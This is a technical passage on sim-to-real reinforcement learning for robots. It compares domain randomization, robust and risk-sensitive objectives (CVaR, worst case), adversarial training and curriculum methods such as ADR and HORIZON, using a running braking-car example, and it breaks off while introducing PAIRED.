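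The brake test poses a similar choice, since it takes a little time on every road and is useful only on ice. If the test lowers the return by c in every episode and prevents a loss of B on ice, then it raises the average return only if ice makes up more than c/B of the training episodes. Suppose B is 50 times c. The agent then has no reason to learn the test if one training episode in a hundred has ice, but it does if one in four has ice. Making ice more common has the same effect on the agent's choice as giving more weight to what happens on ice. This is an argument for exaggerating the frequency of ice only if the stated reward undervalues safety. If the reward exactly matches what the designers want, then the agent was right to skip the test when ice was rare.

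### When there are many parameters

Friction and mass vary continuously, so the simulator has zero probability of drawing their exact real values. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore extended their theorem to infinite sets of worlds, assuming that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real world. The bound then has the probability of drawing a world close to the real one in its denominator, so the guarantee weakens as that probability shrinks.

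Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, pointed out that uniform sampling makes this probability exponentially small as the number of parameters grows. To see why, count a simulated value as close if it differs from the real one by no more than a tenth of the range. For a real value away from the edges, one uniform draw is close with probability 0.2. For k independent parameters, the probability that all of them are close is

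0.2^k.

The chance that a simulated arm is close to the real one in every respect is about one in ten million with ten parameters. With the 95 parameters of the puck experiment, it is less than one in 10^66, so Peng and colleagues almost certainly never simulated such an arm.

The policy nevertheless worked on the real arm, probably because many of the 95 parameters hardly affect the task, so their simulated values can be badly wrong without doing harm. The theorem allows for this, since worlds can count as close if the policy earns nearly the same return in them, but it doesn't identify which parameters matter. If many do, the argument depends on carry-over even when every real value lies inside its training range, because the policy will not have trained on anything near the real combination.

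Hu and colleagues proved a different guarantee for worst-case training, which minimises the largest loss across the allowed worlds and so does not depend on drawing a world near the real one. The loss again grows roughly with the square root of H. Their proof applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise and still assumes that the real system is among the simulated ones. It also requires the real system to be stable without control, which excludes an upright pendulum. As far as Xu and Tran know, every existing bound for domain randomization requires a finite set of actions or a stricter condition, whereas their motor's voltage can take any value in a range.

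### Transfer without randomized dynamics

The experiments on the Laikago robot challenge the idea that varied physics is necessary. In an earlier project, policies for this robot failed on the real machine unless they adapted there. Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies with fixed simulator parameters, and the policies worked on the real robot without further training. While trotting, the real robot stayed up with an extra load of 10 kilograms and with an added control delay of 16 milliseconds. It also walked on gentle slopes, which were not part of its training.

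The simulator's actual errors were much smaller than this. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the real delay was usually less than 4 milliseconds. The fixed policy could already tolerate the difference between simulation and reality, so coverage did not require wider ranges.

Xie and colleagues traced the earlier failure to two design choices. The earlier project used a stiff gain, the setting that determines how hard a motor pulls its joint towards the target angle. Its gain was 220, compared with 40 in theirs. The earlier policy also received no estimate of the body's velocity, while theirs did. When they raised the gain to 160 or removed the velocity estimate, the policies failed on the real robot, with or without randomization. Adding sideways pushes during training did not make up for the missing velocity estimate.

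Xie and colleagues also measured how much disturbance these altered policies could withstand in simulation. The randomized versions had trained with body masses from 80 to 120 per cent of the default, delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and varied inertia and gain. The researchers deliberately left pushes out of this training to find out whether varying the other conditions would help the policies withstand pushes.

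| Policy | Training | Largest extra mass | Longest delay | Strongest sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | fixed | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N |
| Trotting, stiff gain | fixed | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N |
| Trotting, stiff gain | randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N |

Each figure is an average over three policies. The randomized policies tolerated delays about twice as long as any in their training, which is strong evidence that their robustness to delay extends beyond the training range. But they withstood weaker pushes on average, and they carried less extra mass even though their training had included varied masses. The trotting results for mass and pushes are uncertain because the three policies differed widely. The mass tests also went far beyond the trained range of roughly 2 kilograms either way,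 so the randomized policies may still have been competent within it. Robustness can evidently carry over well to one kind of change and badly to another, so designers cannot assume that exaggerating one parameter will protect against an unrelated error, as the wider range of grips protected against late brakes.

Randomization also slowed the robot when the policy did not need it. With the soft gain and the velocity estimate restored, the trotting robot reached 1.1 metres per second after fixed training but only 0.9 after randomized training, both in simulation and in reality. When Xie and colleagues varied only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the policy tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot, whereas a policy trained without varied delays failed above 17 milliseconds. They therefore recommend finding out which errors cause a policy to fail and varying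 only the corresponding parameters.

These results come from one robot and from moderate gaits, and Xie and colleagues expected larger reality gaps for running and jumping. To protect the hardware, they tested only one policy per gait on the real robot. A policy passed if the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, even if it did not follow the commanded speed. They also accepted that some robots and tasks need varied training. Minitaur, another small quadruped, had such a long control delay that its designers needed to vary the delay in training. ANYmal needed varied terrain in training for outdoor walking, where the policy had to adapt to the ground without visual input.

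## Training for the average, the tail or the worst case

A varied simulator gives each policy one result per simulated world, but training optimizes a single score. Designers can score a policy by its average result over all the worlds, its average over the worst few, or its result in the worst one. Training in the same simulator can produce a different policy under each of these objectives.

### The braking car under three objectives

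Suppose every dry road has a grip of 0.8 and every icy road 0.2, and the car cannot tell them apart or test its brakes. A late-braking policy brakes 25.5 metres from the obstacle, which is just enough to stop on a dry road but leads to a crash on ice. An early-braking policy brakes at 102 metres and never crashes.

Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and each metre of needless early braking carries a penalty of 0.1. On a dry road, early braking wastes 76.5 metres, for a penalty of 7.65, and late braking has no penalty. On ice, early braking has no penalty, and late braking causes a crash, for a penalty of 1,000. The return is the negative of the penalty.

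The average objective is the expected return J(π) used so far. If ice occurs in a fraction p of stops, the average penalty is 1,000p for late braking and 7.65(1 − p) for early braking. The two are equal when p is 7.65/1,007.65, so early braking has the lower average penalty only if ice occurs in more than about 0.76 per cent of stops.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a chosen worst fraction α of cases. If J(π, θ) is again the expected return in world θ, and q is the return that separates this fraction from the rest, then

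CVaR(π) = E[ J(π, θ) | J(π, θ) ≤ q ].

With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. The formula suits returns that vary continuously. When many cases tie, as they do here, one has to average exactly the worst fraction α. For example, let ice occur in 0.1 per cent of stops and let α be 1 per cent. The worst 1 per cent of stops under late braking are the 0.1 per cent that end in a crash and another 0.9 per cent that cost nothing, so their average cost is

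(0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 0) / 0.01 = 100.

Under early braking, each of the worst 1 per cent costs 7.65.

The worst-case objective considers only the least favourable world in an allowed set Θ:

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ) ].

| Objective, with ice in 0.1% of stops | Cost of late braking | Cost of early braking | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 7.64 | late |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 100 | 7.65 | early |
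| Worst case | 1,000 | 7.65 | early |

The average is the right objective for a large fleet if the designers know how often ice occurs and have set the right penalty for a crash. Over a million stops, late braking incurs a total penalty of 1 million, compared with 7.64 million for early braking. But it causes 1,000 crashes, and optimizing the average means accepting them in exchange for the time saved elsewhere. Designers who reject that exchange can raise the penalty for a crash, limit crashes through a separate constraint, or choose another objective.

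CVaR suits designers who care most about bad outcomes and have a rough idea of how often they occur. If ice occurs in only one stop in a million, the average loss from late braking over the worst 1 per cent of stops falls to 0.1, and CVaR favours late braking again, while the worst-case objective still favours early braking. The main objection to CVaR is that it ignores everything outside the chosen fraction α, and no principle determines how large α should be. With ice in 0.1 per cent of stops, CVaR favours early braking for any α below about 13 per cent and late braking above it.

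CVaR and exaggerated variability can have much the same effect. When ice occurs in 0.1 per cent of stops, it makes up a tenth of the worst 1 per cent under late braking. A designer who simulated ice in a tenth of all stops and trained for the average would compare costs similar to those under CVaR, 100 for late braking and 6.89 for early braking. However, exaggerated variability keeps the same emphasis on ice throughout training, whereas the worst cases used by CVaR change with the policy. Once the car brakes early, its worst stops are those on dry roads, where it wastes time.

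### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the formal name for the combination of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities introduced earlier. In a robust Markov decision process, the designers know only that the transition probabilities P lie somewhere in a set 𝒫. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the problem, the aim is to find

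max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected return. One can picture this as a game in which the designers choose a policy and then an opponent, usually called nature, chooses the most damaging transition probabilities in the set.

The best argument for this objective is that it gives a guarantee without anyone having to know how likely each condition is. Suppose the designers construct 𝒫 from measurements by a method that includes the true transition probabilities 95 per cent of the time. The resulting policy then has at least a 95 per cent chance of earning its calculated worst-case return or more, because when 𝒫 contains the true probabilities, the real return cannot be lower than the minimum over 𝒫.

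The main objection is that the most extreme member of the set can determine the policy on its own. If the designers lower the least grip in the set from 0.2 to 0.1, the car has to start braking at 204 metres instead of 102. The penalty for each dry stop rises from 7.65 to about 17.8, even if no car ever meets a road that slippery. A set that contains an impossible task can also give every policy the same worst case, so the objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

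### Choosing the worst condition separately in every state

Grand-Clément shows that for a general set 𝒫, merely calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every such problem. The calculation becomes manageable if nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Mathematicians call such a set rectangular, because any allowed choice in one state can accompany any allowed choice in another. The best guaranteed return V(s) from each state then satisfies

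V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s')[ r(s, a, s') + γV(s') ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed probabilities for the next state s', and the sum runs over all next states. A computer can start with a guess for V and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle.

The drawback of this convenience is that the worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. For example, suppose a drone flies one kilometre out and one kilometre back at an airspeed of 10 metres per second, with a steady wind of up to 5 metres per second along its route. The wind slows the drone on one leg and speeds it up on the other, so the round trip takes at most 267 seconds. If the wind can be set separately for each leg, the worst case is a headwind both ways, and the trip takes 400 seconds. Designers who planned for this would fit a battery 50% larger than any steady wind requires.

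In the braking example, separate choices don't harm a policy without memory, because low grip is the worst condition at every speed and distance. But they make the brake test useless. If the grip can be 0.8 during the test and 0.1 afterwards, the car has to brake for ice on every road, whatever the test result. This caution makes sense on a road with patches of black ice but not on one with a uniform surface.

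Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much memory can help when nature must choose one world and keep to it. At every second step, the agent picks one of two actions. In one world, the first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Without memory, the agent can do no better than pick at random. With memory, it tries one action, sees whether it earns the reward and then always makes the right choice. If γ is 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 4.29.

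One proposal for reducing the pessimism is to link the uncertainty across states. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, observed that in many applications the same few factors influence the transitions in every state. They therefore wrote each set of transition probabilities as a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions, called factors, and took the worst case over the factors instead of the individual transitions. In two numerical examples, the resulting policy outperformed one trained on a rectangular set, both in the worst case and under nominal conditions.

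Grand-Clément's 2026 notes qualify this result. If nature can choose each factor independently and the reward does not depend on the next state, letting nature recombine the transitions separately for each state and action does not change the worst-case return of any policy without memory. Each factor is a distribution over next states, so the most damaging version from one state is also the most damaging from every other. Unlike in the drone example, there is no conflict between states. The improvement in the earlier examples therefore probably came from a more realistic set of transitions within each state rather than from the links between states.

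Another approach limits how often the transition probabilities can depart from their nominal values, for example to k times per episode. The best policy then depends on how many departures have already happened. Grand-Clément points out that an agent often cannot know this number, because an unlucky outcome under the nominal probabilities can look the same as a departure.

### EPOpt: learning from the worst runs

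The equation for V(s) is practical when there are few states, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, instead approximated CVaR by sampling. Their main test used a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The training distribution varied its torso mass between 3 and 9 units, along with ground friction, joint damping and inertia. Each round of training had four steps:

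1. Draw 240 worlds from the training distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each world.
3. Rank the runs by return and keep the worst tenth, which leaves 24.
4. Use only these runs to update the policy, then start again with new worlds.

Each world gets only one run, so the worst tenth of runs can include unlucky runs in easy worlds as well as typical runs in hard ones. The method therefore only approximates the average return in the worst tenth of worlds.

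Training on the worst runs from the beginning was unstable. An untrained policy produces few good runs, and discarding the best leaves it even fewer to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the chosen fraction of worst runs for the next 100. They also needed a good estimate of the expected return at each point in a run to identify which actions had done better than expected. Without it, performance fell quickly after the switch to the worst tenth.

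They then tested the policies across a grid of different hoppers:

| Runs used in the second half of training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| all, but from one average hopper | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |

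Training on the worst tenth reduced the mean return by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th-percentile return. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper stayed upright for the whole run. By that measure, the policy trained for the average fell in more than a quarter of the tests, compared with fewer than one in ten for the policy trained on the worst tenth. This is strong evidence that a policy can have a good average return and still fail often.

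Training on a smaller fraction was not always better. Training on the worst 5 per cent lowered both the 10th percentile and the mean, perhaps because each update used only 12 runs. Training on the worst half gave a slightly lower 10th percentile than training on everything. The small differences may be due to chance, since the table does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

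The policy trained on the worst tenth also worked across a broad range of torso masses when every hopper in training had the same mass and only the other three properties varied. It did not work as well as a policy trained on different masses.

Dangerous conditions that are rare are hard to sample. If ice occurs in 0.1 per cent of simulated stops, about four in five batches of 240 contain no ice, and training on those batches does nothing to discourage late braking. The designers can solve this by simulating ice more often, but exaggeration and tail training then reinforce each other. If ice occurs at every fourth simulated stop, the worst tenth of a late-braking policy's runs are likely to be all crashes. Tail training then favours early braking almost regardless of how rare ice really is, as worst-case training does.

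### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

EPOpt finds difficult worlds by drawing many and discarding the easy ones. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a second agent, the adversary, to create the difficulty. They reasoned that many differences between simulation and reality act like extra forces. For example, if a 1,500-kilogram car brakes on a dry road with a grip of 0.8, a push of about 8,800 newtons from behind makes it slow down as though the grip were 0.2.

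The adversary pushed the simulated robot at points the researchers had chosen, such as the hopper's foot. Its reward at each step was the negative of the robot's, so it learned to push where pushing did the most damage. Training alternated between the two policies, improving the robot's for some rounds while the adversary's stayed fixed, and then the reverse.

The limit on the adversary's force plays a similar role to α in CVaR. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and raising it makes the robot practise in worse cases. In the car example, a limit of about 1,500 newtons would let the adversary imitate a grip of 0.7, but not ice. Too high a limit makes training unstable or the task impossible.

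Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without one on each of five simulated tasks. The policies trained with an adversary generally performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The hopper's adversary had learned to push upward while the foot was on the ground. This reduced friction, so the robot had in effect trained on slippery ground that nobody had programmed.

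Training with an adversary lowered scores only slightly, if at all, in tests without one. On a running task with a simulated two-legged cheetah, the best policy trained this way scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy. On a walking task, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. Adversarial training scored about 1 per cent less on swimming and hopping, and both methods reached the maximum on balancing a pendulum. Worst-case training need not make a policy worse in typical cases, at least when the disturbances are moderate and ordinary training often settles on a poor policy.

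A robot trained with this method may learn to defeat only one particular adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while the adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north all the time and may fall over when the wind stops. Similarly, in the paper's experiments, policies trained against a single adversary did well against it, but many did badly against adversaries from other training runs.

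### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained each robot against several adversaries, which started with different random network weights. One adversary was picked at random for each episode. The robot learned from every episode, while each adversary learned only from the episodes it was picked for. If the robot leaned too far into a north wind, another adversary could get more reward by blowing from the south. Robots trained against three adversaries also performed well against adversaries from other training runs.

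The adversaries could alter only the robot's motor commands, by up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. Vinitsky and colleagues tested the policies on robots with different masses and friction to see whether training against the adversaries carried over to other changes. They also trained a policy by domain randomization on the same ranges of mass and friction, which gave it an advantage in this test. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

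| Simulated robot | No variation | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Cheetah | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |

Training against one adversary barely changed the scores of the cheetah and the ant and slightly lowered the hopper's. This conflicts with the earlier results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues had helped their adversary by choosing where it could push. Training against several adversaries worked better than training against one on all three robots, but the gain on the ant was under 2 per cent.

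Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the ant, as expected for a policy tested on the range it was trained on. On the cheetah it scored 32 per cent lower than training without variation. Friction in the simulator had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, and the policy did well on the most slippery ground but badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the best method for the cheetah too.

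Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the average objective, which lets a policy do worse in some worlds if it does better in others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy trained without variation averaged 5,659 over the same range, and a policy that maximised the average would have scored at least about as much. Training must have got stuck on a worse policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimisation difficulties contributed. The cheetah result is therefore better evidence that a badly chosen range can disrupt training than that the average is the wrong objective.

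In further tests on the hopper, robustness improved with up to three adversaries, then tended to decline as more were added, up to eleven, the most that fit in the computers' memory. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of practice fixed, so each additional adversary left less for the others. They suspect that the robot learned to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but they did not test this.

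## How far to widen the simulator, and in what order

Whichever objective the designers choose, the result depends on which worlds the simulator samples. On the simulated cheetah, for example, domain randomization did worst with one range of friction and best with another. The designers have to decide which parameters to vary, how widely, in what combinations and how often, and whether to use the full range from the start or widen it as the policy improves.

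### Which parameters to vary

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a riderless bicycle to race down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich at up to 5 metres per second. They varied far fewer parameters than an earlier project on the same robot but gave each one a wider range, because they found this easier to tune. Friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 and mass from 90 to 110 per cent of nominal, and sudden pushes changed the robot's velocity by up to 0.6 metres per second. Jenelten and colleagues do not compare these ranges with measured variation on the trail, so the ranges may be wide without exceeding it.

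Varying the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle, although varying the steering controller's settings had helped a great deal on the robot-driven scooter. The important parameters evidently differ from one machine to another. Starting the bicycle at a random forward speed of up to 2 metres per second let the agent discover stable riding almost at once, though this had little to do with the reality gap.

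Jenelten and colleagues also trained a policy without randomization or sensor noise and compared it with a randomized policy in a simulator with both switched off. The unrandomized policy survived 94 per cent of runs on average and the randomized one 89 per cent, at similar speeds. On the real robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Each simulated result comes from a single training run, but the failure on the real robot was clear. The designers could not have learned from scores under nominal conditions that they needed randomization, or how much.

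Real failures are more informative. In 67 failed outdoor runs, the bicycle left the trail 23 times, slipped on dry gravel 20 times and hit obstacles too thin for its height map 14 times. Errors in the map caused the other 10 failures. A wider range of friction might reduce the slipping, but it cannot help a policy avoid a root missing from its map. The team widened the ranges slightly before the last day of testing. The distance the bicycle covered before falling did not differ significantly from that on two earlier days, although other parts of the system had also changed.

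### Range and shape

Besides setting a range, the designers choose how often the simulator draws each value within it. Even with uniform sampling, the result depends on which quantity they sample. Suppose they draw the car's grip uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9. The required stopping distance then ranges from 23 to 204 metres. Only one draw in eight has a grip below 0.2, but those draws produce every stopping distance above 102 metres, which is more than half of the range. If the designers drew the stopping distance uniformly instead, more than half of the training episodes would have a grip below 0.2, as on ice.

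The designers must also decide which parameters to draw together. A tyre has a static friction coefficient, which applies until it starts to slide, and a dynamic one, which applies while it slides and cannot be higher. The software that Jenelten and colleagues used draws both independently from the same range. In half of all draws, the dynamic value comes out higher and the software lowers it to the static one, so half of the simulated surfaces have equal coefficients. Jenelten and colleagues instead drew the dynamic value first, then the static value from the part of the range above it. They considered discarding impossible pairs, but this would have pushed the dynamic values towards the low end.

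For a range of 0.5 to 1.2, the averages work out as follows:

| Sampling method | Surfaces with equal values | Mean static friction | Mean dynamic friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw both, then lower the dynamic value if necessary | 50% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Draw both and discard impossible pairs | 0% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Draw the dynamic value, then a higher static one | 0% | 1.03 | 0.85 |

The method they chose covers the possible pairs more evenly, but it also gives the bicycle more grip on average than the software's default. Nobody tested whether the extra grip contributed to the slipping on gravel. Designers can therefore make training harder or easier without changing the ends of any range.

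### How often to redraw

Earlier experiments mostly drew physical parameters once per episode. In the bicycle project, the simulator drew friction and mass once, at the start of training. It ran 4,096 bicycles in parallel, so the policy still learned from thousands of combinations. It redrew external forces and joint friction every episode, and pushed each bicycle at random intervals of 2 to 12 seconds.

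Redrawing too often can cancel much of the variation. Suppose the simulator chose a new grip between 0.1 and 0.9 every tenth of a second. A stop would take about four seconds and include about 40 grips, which would average roughly 0.5. Nearly all stops would then take between 30 and 50 metres, and the agent would never practise a whole stop on ice. Brake tests would also become useless.

### Widening the range as the policy improves

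The bicycle's physical parameters varied over their full ranges from the start, but its terrain became harder in stages, a schedule researchers call a curriculum. A simulated bicycle that reached the end of its trail moved up to a harder level, and one that failed moved down.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, applied a similar idea to the simulator parameters themselves. Their method, Automatic Domain Randomization, starts with a single world based on measurements of the real robot, so the lower and upper ends of each range are equal. It then repeats these steps:

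1. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random. Fix the parameter at that end, and draw the others from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches in the episode.
3. After enough runs at that end, average the results. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold or below, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is.
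4. Clear the results for that end and continue.

Between these tests, the simulator draws all parameters from their current ranges to produce ordinary training episodes. Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width of the d ranges by their entropy,

H = (1/d) × Σ log(upper end − lower end),

so doubling the width of every range raises H by log 2.

The method does not require an estimate of how much the real world varies. It keeps widening the ranges as long as the policy succeeds, and Akkaya and colleagues expected them to grow far beyond what people would set by hand. How far they grow therefore depends heavily on the definition of success. If the car only has to avoid a collision, it can succeed at ever lower grips by braking earlier, until the braking distance exceeds its sensor's range. Suppose it must also stop within 50 metres of the obstacle, and the upper end of the grip range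 stays at 0.9. If the car cannot sense the grip, no braking point works at both ends once the lower end falls below about 0.28.

Testing one end at a time can also miss bad combinations. Suppose the car's sensor reaches 250 metres and its speed varies from 10 to 25 metres per second. At a grip of 0.1, the car can stop within 250 metres from any speed up to about 22 metres per second, which covers four-fifths of the speed range. With an upper threshold of 80 per cent, the test could pass and the grip range would widen, even though stopping from 25 metres per second takes 319 metres.

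Akkaya and colleagues expanded the simulator's ranges gradually because a policy learns more easily if it first masters one world, and because adjusting dozens of ranges by hand becomes impractical. They also hypothesised that a network with memory, trained on more worlds than it can memorise, would learn to adapt to whatever world it is in.

This method was used to train the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. An ordinary puzzle program chose the moves, and a policy trained only in simulation carried them out. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During those months, the team also improved the simulator, the algorithm and the network. Better calibration of the hand had also helped significantly, so we can't tell from this demonstration how much of the success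 came from widening the simulator.

### Choosing worlds within a fixed range

In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues kept the ranges fixed and changed how often the simulator drew each value. They first tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft that must land softly. Its main engine had a default strength of 13 and a full training range of 8 to 20. Weaker engines made the task harder, and below 7.5 it was unsolvable. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 performed better across the whole range than one trained uniformly on all of it. Uniform sampling draws from that harder part of the range only a quarter of the time.

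Designers seldom know in advance which simulator settings will be difficult for the policy. Mehta and colleagues therefore ran the same policy in randomized worlds and in a fixed reference world, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart. A second learning program chose the randomized worlds and earned more reward when the classifier recognised their runs, which led it to pick worlds where the policy behaved differently than in the reference world. As the policy improved in those worlds, the runs became harder to tell apart, and the program moved on to others. In the landing task, it sampled engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and finally on weak ones.

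However, a policy can behave differently and still behave well. A car that tests its brakes and correctly keeps them on when it finds ice behaves differently from one on a dry road, so the classifier could keep directing practice to ice after the policy has mastered it. Behaviour can also differ in impossible worlds. In the landing task, Mehta and colleagues already knew where the limit was, so their range excluded these worlds.

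*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) presents another method, DORAEMON, which looks for the widest training distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

maximise H(ρ) subject to P(success under ρ) ≥ a chosen threshold.

Here H(ρ) is again entropy, which is larger when probability is spread more evenly over more conditions. The threshold applies to the success rate over the whole distribution, so the policy may fail in some parts of it. Suppose the car brakes 102 metres from the obstacle, and the simulator draws grip uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9. The car crashes when grip is below 0.2, which happens in one draw in eight, so it succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time and meets a threshold of 85 per cent. Automatic Domain Randomization would test the lower end separately, where the car crashes every time, and narrow the range. DORAEMON can therefore keep difficult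 conditions in training while they are rare, but meeting its threshold does not ensure that the policy succeeds in them.

### Conditions too hard to learn from

In the algorithms described so far, the agent learns from data that its own current policy produces. Suppose the car has learned to brake 25.5 metres from the obstacle at a grip of 0.8, and the designers add ice with a grip of 0.1. If every crash carries the same penalty, braking at 30 metres lowers the return, because the car still crashes on ice and loses time on the dry road. The same is true of any earlier braking point short of 204 metres, where the car can stop in time on ice. If the designers instead lower the grip to 0.75, the car only needs to brake 1.7 metres earlier, which random exploration can easily find. Such a condition is recoverable, meaning that the current policy makes mistakes in it but the agent can learn to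 correct them.

When many simulator parameters vary at once, wide ranges can leave few combinations that the policy can handle. If the current policy can cope only with the milder half of each range, then with four independent parameters it can handle one draw in 16. With seven, it can handle one in 128, and nearly all the training data comes from runs that fail early.

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a curriculum to widen simulator variability for four-legged robots. It groups the simulator parameters into seven factors: motors, mass, pushes, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting position. The outer limits are deliberately extreme. The range for mass starts at 0.9–1.1 times normal and can widen to 0.4–5 times, while the range for friction starts at 0.4–2.0 and can widen to 0.05–6.

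HORIZON widens one factor at a time and trains the policy on the wider range. The new range must then pass two gates:

- The robot must stay up for at least 85 per cent of the full episode on average and follow its commanded motion closely enough.
- Back in the last range that passed, the policy's return must not be more than 5 per cent lower than before, and its error in following commands must not be more than 5 per cent higher.

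If the range passes both gates, HORIZON saves the policy and the state of the training. If it fails either one, HORIZON restores the last saved version, a step called rollback, and tries another factor or a smaller expansion. A retry lies 40 per cent of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one:

next limit = mastered limit + 0.4 × (failed limit − mastered limit).

For example, if the car has mastered grips down to 0.6 but failed at 0.3, the next attempt goes down to 0.48. If that fails too, the following attempt goes down only to about 0.55.

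The second gate matters because a policy can pass the first by getting worse in conditions it already handled. A car that starts to brake at 204 metres on every road stops safely on ice but earns less return on dry roads. The records of about 1,500 expansion attempts support having both gates. The range grew further within the next three decisions after 86 per cent of the attempts that passed both gates, compared with 56 per cent of those that passed only the first. Small losses can still build up because each comparison is with the most recent saved policy. In principle, fourteen consecutive losses of 5 per cent would halve the original return.

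Training on the full range from the start collapsed, and the robots could not stay up reliably. Gradual expansion without rollback also failed. With rollback, some failures were temporary, so failing at one stage of training does not show that a condition is permanently too hard. For example, an expansion of the motor factor failed after about 4,500 rounds of training, but the policy later mastered a much wider range. By the end, HORIZON had covered 46 per cent of the extreme range for motors, compared with 4 per cent under ordinary randomization.

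### Why fewer factors can work better

Bai and colleagues then asked whether a policy should train on all seven factors. They tried pairs of factors and chose a core of four: motors, mass, pushes and centre of mass. For the hardest test, they set all seven factors beyond realistic limits at once. An episode counted as a success if the robot stayed up for at least 95 per cent of it and followed its commands closely. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

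| Training | All seven factors | Motors only | Pushes only | Contact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four factors | 36.8% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% |
| HORIZON, seven factors | 28.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 98.5% |
| Baseline labelled "ADR" | 14.7% | 50.0% | 9.4% | 54.7% |

The four-factor policy did better when all the factors were varied at once, even though its curriculum had not widened three of them. Bai and colleagues attribute this to additional factors diluting the training by taking up time and leaving fewer recoverable combinations of the difficult factors. The seven-factor policy did better on ground contact alone, and also on inertia and starting position.

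The four-factor policy won only three of six further combinations that Bai and colleagues had not used to choose the core factors, and the other policy won the rest. When they tested the four core factors together, alone or with one other factor, the four-factor policy won by 9 to 13 percentage points. Training on a small set of factors therefore seems to help mainly when those factors account for most of the danger.

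The comparison with "ADR" is weaker evidence. The initials could stand for Automatic or Active Domain Randomization. Bai and colleagues cite the active method but describe the baseline as adaptive widening, which fits the automatic one better. They also fixed the baseline's schedule in advance instead of tuning it to the test, and did not give each method the same computing time. One version of adaptive widening did badly on their task, but this does not establish how well either original method would do.

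Bai and colleagues altered a real robot by adding 15-centimetre leg extensions, locking knees and attaching iron balls of 3 or 5 kilograms. Under a policy trained with narrow randomization, the robot could not walk forwards on the extensions and lost its balance when its front knees were locked. The HORIZON policy coped with such changes without further training, but Bai and colleagues do not report how many real trials succeeded.

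### Conditions that no policy can survive

Rollback cannot distinguish a condition that is too hard for now from one that is impossible. Suppose the car's sensor reaches 250 metres and the car travels at 20 metres per second. It can stop in time on ice with a grip of 0.1, which takes 204 metres, but not with a grip of 0.05, which takes 408. A policy that brakes late crashes in both cases, but it can learn to avoid the crash only in the first.

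Impossible conditions also undermine worst-case training. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method that chooses training worlds by regret instead. Regret is the return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy for that world:

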